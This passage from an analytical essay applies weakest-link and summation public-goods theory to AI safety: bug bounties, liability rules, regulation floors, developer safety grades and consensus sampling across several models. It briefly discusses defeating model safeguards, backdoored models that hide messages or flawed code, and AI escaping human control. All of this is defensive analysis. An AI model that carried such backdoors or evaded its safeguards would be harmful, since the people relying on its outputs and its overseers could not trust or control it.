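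Accurate reports can still be unimportant. Anthropic sent curl 45 reports in November, and the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, by Stenberg's count in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. In June, an engineer from Trail of Bits had spent a week on curl's code in a project with OpenAI, which produced 22 issues. Curl had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability by the time Stenberg's newsletter of 12 June 2026 went out.

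People who run the same AI tools also report the same faults. Suppose a system has 100 faults and a popular tool can find 40 of them. If 100 people run the tool and each finds 36 of those 40, the developer receives 3,600 reports covering at most 40 faults, and the other 60 go unreported. Even at ten minutes each, sorting the duplicates would take almost 600 hours. Ten people with independent methods who each found 20 faults would send 200 reports covering about 89 different faults. Using tools from several companies solves only part of the problem, because different AI models often miss the same faults.

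A developer can avoid many of these duplicates by running the common tools itself and paying outsiders only for faults that those runs missed. Curl has added its own AI code analysers and AI reviewers, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). These tools may leave fewer faults for others to report, but so far the reports have kept coming.

The developer can also spread the sorting among more people. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked reporters to file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that more than 90% of past submissions were below high severity. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but says the maintainers are overloaded and see no alternative.

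At this point, a funder would help more by paying for sorting than for more searching. But users may not volunteer the money. In July 2026, curl's maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports, while companies with paid support contracts kept their usual service. No new companies bought contracts. Stenberg concludes in a post on the break (in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*) that commercial users were not worried. Free riding could also explain the lack of new contracts, because every company could expect the maintainers to return in August whether or not it paid.

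### Making faults easier to report

Maillart and colleagues recommend making it easy to report a fault and collect the reward, partly so that researchers are less tempted to sell their finds on the black market. When they gave that advice, a good report took hours to write. Now that AI can write one in minutes, organisers also have to make reports easy to read. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting a long AI-generated text. An AI model's answers vary, so a report of a fault in one would be more useful if it included how often the fault appears in, say, twenty attempts.

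Unlike bounty hunters, ordinary users come across faults by accident and gain little by reporting them. Suppose a rare malfunction affects 5,000 users of a chatbot. If reporting it means finding an email address and describing what happened, perhaps one in a thousand will bother, and the developer will get five complaints. If a button sends the conversation to the developer, with the user's consent, and one in twenty presses it, the developer will get 250 examples. These reports are useful because they repeat each other. A bounty that pays only the first person to report a fault would discourage the repeat reports.

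### Signs that the problem is not summation

Adding searchers is the wrong response when the existing ones keep finding the same shallow faults. Suppose a developer's first 100 reports describe 40 different faults, four of them serious, while the next 100 describe only eight new ones, none serious. If a specialist then finds three more serious faults in two weeks, the search for serious faults is closer to a best-shot problem, and the bounty money would be better spent on the specialist. Without a specialist's search or planted faults for comparison, the developer could not tell whether the crowd had missed serious faults or none remained.

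Most of the recent findings in curl are minor, but in autumn 2026 somebody reported a flaw so serious that the maintainers brought forward their next release. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) describes it as only the third high-severity flaw since 2021. The many reports therefore included at least one serious flaw, but a single case can't show whether it was found because there were many searchers or because one of them was skilled.

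Duplicate reports of a serious fault deserve attention even though they add no new fault to the list. If six people independently report the same fault within a week, an attacker can probably find it too, so the developer should fix it first.

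## What to do when every checkpoint must hold

More searchers do little good when an attacker can choose the weakest checkpoint. A regulator can set a minimum standard for everyone, and courts can make anyone who falls below it pay for the damage. The stronger parties can help the weakest one. Engineers can also redesign the system so that a single failure no longer decides the outcome.

The right remedy depends on why the weakest party is weak. If a company is holding back only because it expects the others to do little, a standard gives them all the same target. If it is saving money at other people's expense, liability takes the saving away. If it can't afford better checks, it needs help, because a strict rule may drive it away. Redesign suits cases where neither rules nor help can reach the weakest party.

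### Why a fine works for a sum but not for a minimum

Take the earlier bank (value 20, cost 2 per unit) and software firm (value 4, cost 1 per unit). Under summation, the bank does all the checking and stops at a 90% chance of a catch. Now suppose the software firm has to pay a fine of 20, the bank's whole loss, whenever a fault gets through. The firm's payoff becomes

4P(X) − 20(1 − P(X)) − x = 24P(X) − 20 − x

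so it adds effort until 24 exp(−X) = 1. That gives a 96% chance, the best level for the two together, and the cheaper checker does the work.

Varian proves this for any two parties. If party 1 has the lower cost and pays a fine equal to party 2's loss, its payoff is v₁P − v₂(1 − P) − c₁x₁. The paper prints a plus sign before the fine, evidently a slip, since that would reward party 1 for failing. Party 1 stops adding effort when (v₁ + v₂)P′ = c₁, where P′ is the rate at which P rises with effort. This is also the condition for the best supply. With more parties, the fine is the sum of everyone else's losses, and it should fall on the party that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, known in law and economics as the "least-cost avoider".

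Suppose instead that the firm is under strict liability, so it must pay the bank 20 whenever the system fails, whether or not the firm was careless. The bank now gets 20 whether the system works or fails, so it has no reason to check anything. Under summation this does no harm, because the firm should be doing all the checking anyway. Under weakest link, the bank has its own checkpoint, and if it does nothing there, protection falls to zero however hard the firm works.

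Fines paid to the state avoid that problem but create another. If two companies each value a catch at 4, pay 1 per unit of effort and owe a fine of 4 when the system fails, any level of effort from zero to 2.08 units is an equilibrium as long as both choose it, although the best level is 1.39. The companies could get stuck at no checking, as before, or check more than is worthwhile.

### A standard of due care

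Varian proposes a negligence rule, in which a court sets the level of effort that counts as due care. When the system fails, a party that met this level owes nothing, and a party that fell short pays for the other's losses.

The court should set due care at the best supply, x\*, where (v₁ + v₂)P′(x\*) = c₁ + c₂. Suppose party 2 meets this standard and party 1 does not. Each further unit of effort gives party 1 a net gain of (v₁ + v₂)P′ − c₁, because it reduces both party 1's own risk and the damages it expects to pay. Below the standard, this gain is greater than c₂ and therefore positive, so party 1 increases its effort until it reaches x\*. It stops there because exceeding party 2's effort would add no protection.

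The rule helps most when the parties differ. In the earlier example of ten companies that value a catch at 4, one company with a unit cost of 2 instead of 1 held everybody to a 50% chance of a catch, when 72.5% would have been best. A due-care standard of 1.29 units closes that gap. The high-cost company spends 2.58 to meet the standard and gets protection worth 2.90, a net gain of only 0.32.

If that company's cost were 4 per unit, the standard would be 1.12 units. Meeting it would cost the company 4.50 for protection worth 2.70, so it would do better to leave. The others gain if its departure closes the route it was guarding, but lose if it keeps operating from a country where no court will enforce the standard and the route stays open.

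Varian remarks in a footnote that a legal standard also helps by giving everyone an obvious equilibrium to choose. How much this helps depends on enforcement. If the ten companies all have a unit cost of 1, a company that does nothing could owe the other nine 36 for a failure. It can avoid that bill by spending 1.39 on checking, so it would check even if nobody else did. But if only one careless company in fifty has to pay, the expected bill is 0.72, and doing nothing is again sensible when the others do nothing. The standard then works only if the companies believe the rest will meet it. The Vienna groups that knew their target and exchanged pledges managed to coordinate without any penalties.

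According to Varian, a negligence rule can also produce the best level of checking under summation or any other structure. That makes it a safer choice than strict liability for a regulator who is unsure which structure applies. The drawback is that the court has to know what each party's checking costs, how much each stands to lose, and how hard each one tried.

### When a weak standard lowers safety

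A standard can also backfire if it covers the wrong party. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, perhaps for medical screening. A regulator announces minimum safety levels, or floors, for one or both. The two companies agree how to split the revenue. The creator then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer. Either company can walk away if it would lose money, in which case both get nothing.

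In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally, Laufer and colleagues' formulas give the following results.

| Floor | Safety after the creator's work | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
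| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the creator | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the creator, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a floor, the creator does a share of the safety work because safety would otherwise be too low to earn much. With a floor of 0.49 on the specialist, the creator can do nothing and still get a final safety level of 0.49. It gives up a little revenue but saves the entire cost of its share. The specialist has to do all the work and barely breaks even.

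When the two split the revenue equally, a safety floor on the specialist has no effect below 0.375, lowers safety between 0.375 and 0.5, and raises it above 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives each some revenue, some floor below the unregulated level lowers safety. The range of harmful floors is narrower when the specialist's share is larger.

Floors on both companies work better than a floor on only one, and both companies earn more than they would with no regulation. They could not achieve this by agreement alone, because the specialist would gain by cutting its effort once the creator had done its part. A law makes the agreement binding, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

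This is a model of summation, since the specialist's work adds to the creator's. In a true weakest-link case the creator could not relax, because nothing the specialist did would make up for it. A low legal minimum might still do harm there, though Laufer and colleagues do not examine how. If companies aim to match the minimum, setting it below their current effort could lead them all to reduce their effort to that level.

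### Helping the weakest party

In a weakest-link structure, a selfish party may gain by giving money away. In *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007) tested this with pairs of students in New Zealand. In one version, the rich player had 8.25 francs of experimental money and the poor player had 1.75. Each divided their money between private spending and a contribution to protection, and the smaller contribution set the level of protection for both.

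Players could contribute only whole francs, so a poor player without help could give at most 1. By the payoff table, the rich player would then earn 19 points and the poor one 9. If the rich player handed over 3 francs, each could contribute 3, and the rich player would earn 27 points and the poor one 25, so even a rich player who cared only about their own earnings would gain from the transfer.

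The helper can give money or do some of the work directly, as American medical teams did in Asia during the SARS outbreak of 2003. Vicary and Sandler (2002) compared the two in *Weakest-link public goods*. According to Lei and colleagues' summary, money may leave both sides better off when they are equally efficient at producing protection. If the helper is more efficient, there is an obvious case for doing the work itself. For example, a developer whose engineers can build a filter at half the price should probably lend the engineers.

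Lei and colleagues chose their numbers so that money and gifts in kind would work equally well in theory, but in practice they did not. The table shows the average level of protection in the last 20 of 30 rounds. The best level was 3.

| Starting money | Gifts of money | Gifts in kind |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

When the gap between rich and poor players was large, poor players who received money kept too much of it for themselves. Gifts in kind made this harder. When the gap was small, gifts in kind left the two contributions unequal more often than money did, so part of the larger contribution was wasted. There were only 10 to 18 pairs in each condition, so the pattern needs confirming. When rich players could choose how to give, they preferred gifts in kind whatever the gap, even though that was not always best for them.

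Money also has to address the cause of the weakness. In Varian's model, a party's effort depends only on what a catch is worth to it and what checking costs, so an unconditional gift doesn't change its effort, but paying part of its checking costs does. If the other nine companies pay half the costs of the one with a unit cost of 2, that company does 1.39 units of checking and everyone's chance of a catch rises from 50% to 75%.

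That subsidy costs 1.39 in total. Each of the nine companies gains about 0.31 from the better protection, after paying for its own extra checking, so together they gain about twice what the subsidy costs. But no single company gains enough to pay the subsidy alone, and each would prefer the other eight to pay. Helping the weakest party is therefore a summation problem inside a weakest-link one, and it may take a levy or a matching fund to get the rich parties to pay.

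Helping only some of the weak parties can still be worthwhile. Barbieri and Malueg (2019) show in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* that when parties don't know one another's costs, lowering even one party's likely costs benefits everyone.

### How far apart the developers are

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, publishes the grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) partly to put pressure on AI companies. Seven outside experts graded the safety practices of nine companies using evidence up to 3 June, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored just above 2, Meta scored 1.32, and the other four (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and DeepSeek) scored less than 0.9.

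For most harms, the lowest score does not set the world's level of protection. If it did, a gap this wide would be alarming. The index grades companies' practices, not their models' capabilities, and a developer's carelessness cannot lead to a harm that its model is too weak to cause. If only three companies' models can cause a harm, the relevant minimum is the lowest score among those three.

Deliberate misuse comes closest to a weakest link, because a person can try another model when one refuses. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated that the cost of reliably defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. It also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use. Such a standard suits a weakest-link problem well because it lets the laggards copy methods that work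 while requiring nothing new of the leaders.

Copying the leader would achieve less in preparing for AI that escapes human control, because no company scored above a D+ in that part of the index. Six of the nine companies failed it.

The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if a model came close to certain dangers. Some of the promises now depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have anything durable to replace it.

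The companies' conditional promises, which the reviewers call moving the goalposts, are what the theory would predict under weakest link, because a company that pauses alone makes the whole sacrifice while the danger continues elsewhere. Such promises could support a joint pause if every company made one and could see whether the others were keeping theirs. Otherwise, each company can cite the others as its reason to continue.

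### Rules that reach only some of the parties

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. An amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

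For now, the Act puts more pressure on the creators of general models than on those who adapt them for high-risk uses. This resembles the row of Laufer and colleagues' table where only the creator has a floor, not the combination that backfires. With a floor only for the creator, there is more safety than under no regulation but less than under floors for both. The comparison is rough because the Act imposes many different duties, not a single level of safety.

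The fine depends on turnover, whereas Varian's fine depends on other people's losses. This difference matters less under a due-care rule, because the penalty only has to exceed what a company saves by falling short. Even so, the fine may be too small. A provider with a turnover of €1 billion can be fined at most €30 million. If skipping the required checks saves it €5 million and the chance of a maximum fine is 10%, the expected fine is only €3 million. Losing access to the European market could be a much bigger threat.

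The Commission can stop the least careful provider from setting the level of safety within Europe by keeping that provider's model off the European market. This does much less against an attacker who uses the same model from another continent.

American lawmakers have the same difficulty with Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the spread of these models among American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs call this spread a security risk that would take years to undo. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

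The least careful developer sets the level of safety for some harms but not others. A ban can prevent harm from a hidden flaw in a model that runs part of the power grid, however careless the developer was. But a ban on federal contractors would not stop criminals from misusing the model, because they could still download it. American open models would not help with that either, unless they were harder to misuse. The risk of misuse grows as the models improve, and researchers say that China's open-weight models are closing the capability gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

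### Calls for a common limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes their suggested metric, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

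Such a limit has a weakest-link structure if any one lab near the frontier can break it. Labs far behind the frontier can't break it yet, so the agreement could start with only a few members. In experiments, small groups have coordinated much better than large ones.

A shared number should also help, as it did in Vienna, but only if it measures the right thing. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's own figures and offering to work together. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, a form of training that can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

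These objections are serious in a weakest-link structure, because if labs can satisfy the measure in different ways, all of them may report the same number while one is far more dangerous than the rest. A rough measure that everyone accepts might still be better than none, provided the labs can replace it when they find a better one.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a wider appeal on the same day as Altman and Brockman. He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

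The items on that list have different structures. Incident reports add up, so disclosure by fifteen countries is useful even if five refuse. Human control is closer to a weakest link, because an AI system that escaped control in one country could do damage in all of them. The G20 is a reasonable forum for the compact, since all nine companies in the index come from countries that take part in it, directly or through the EU. But a general principle doesn't set a level to match, so for human control the compact would need to specify what a developer must be able to do, such as shut down every copy of a model within an hour.

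### Making one failure matter less

Working around a careless party is sometimes cheaper than improving it. On the square island that Brooks describes, the nervous resident can be safe behind three sides of dyke, while a dyke around the whole island needs four. If the other resident puts no value on protection, the fourth side is wasted, and a common standard would be worse than letting the nervous resident build alone. The same reasoning favours isolating a badly run supplier's software from the rest of a network when the supplier has little to protect and would be expensive to reform.

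With AI models, a company can also run several at once and compare them. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that makes the combined system almost as safe as the safest few of its models, even if nobody knows which ones those are.

The user chooses how many of the models to assume are safe (s) and how many attempts to allow (R).

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write an answer.
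2. Ask every model how likely it would have been to write exactly that answer.
3. Average the s lowest of these probabilities, and divide by the average of them all.
4. Release the answer with a probability equal to that ratio. Otherwise start again, and give no answer after R failed attempts.

If all the models give an answer the same probability, its ratio is 1 and it is always released. Suppose one of three models has a hidden defect and gives a harmful answer half the time, while the other two would each give it once in a million times. Picking a model at random would produce the harmful answer about 17% of the time. With s set to 2, the ratio for that answer is about six in a million, and the chance of releasing it on any one attempt is one in a million.

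In general, with R attempts, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. With 50 attempts in this example, this limit is 1 in 20,000. More attempts increase the risk but make it less likely that the user gets no answer. If the two safe models put at least 20% of their probability on the same answers, the method gives no answer at most 35% of the time with 10 attempts and at most 0.5% of the time with 50.

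The guarantee holds even if no one recognises the harmful answer. This helps against dangers such as a secret message in ordinary text or a deliberate flaw in a program, which in some cases no inspection can reliably find. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in two of the three models.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Two harmless models may almost never write the same long answer, in which case the method would rarely produce anything. It offers no protection if all the models are unsafe, and the risk builds up over repeated use. Many tricks for getting past safeguards work on several models at once, so the method should be better at stopping planted faults than at stopping misuse. It also protects only those who use it, so a hospital could run three models this way and still be attacked by someone using a fourth.

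### Money in the wrong places

Funders who mistake another structure for weakest link tend to spread money evenly, including on posts that hardly matter. Suppose a funder has twelve units of effort for six posts and gives two to each. By the formula used earlier for twelve units, each post catches 39% of the problems that reach it. If four of the posts guard nothing that an attacker wants, splitting their eight units equally between the other two would raise the share that each of those catches to 78%.

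Where harm enters a system helps show whether attackers are targeting its weakest checkpoint. Suppose the worst-monitored checkpoint handles 10% of the traffic. If 60% of the damage comes through it, attackers are probably seeking it out, and it should get most of the money. If the share is closer to 12%, harm is occurring more or less at random, and improving any busy checkpoint would help as much. Investigators should trace the damage back to its source instead of counting each checkpoint's own reports, because the worst-monitored checkpoint will also detect the smallest share of the harm passing through it.

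Another clue is whether careless parties harm careful ones. If banks with good filters suffer no more harm when other banks use the same model carelessly, they are already protecting themselves, and a rule that brings every bank up to the same level may achieve very little. A regulator can test this before imposing the rule by paying to improve the few weakest checkpoints for six months and seeing whether the total damage falls. If the damage only moves to the next-weakest checkpoints, the problem does have a weakest-link structure, and the money has to go to those checkpoints too.
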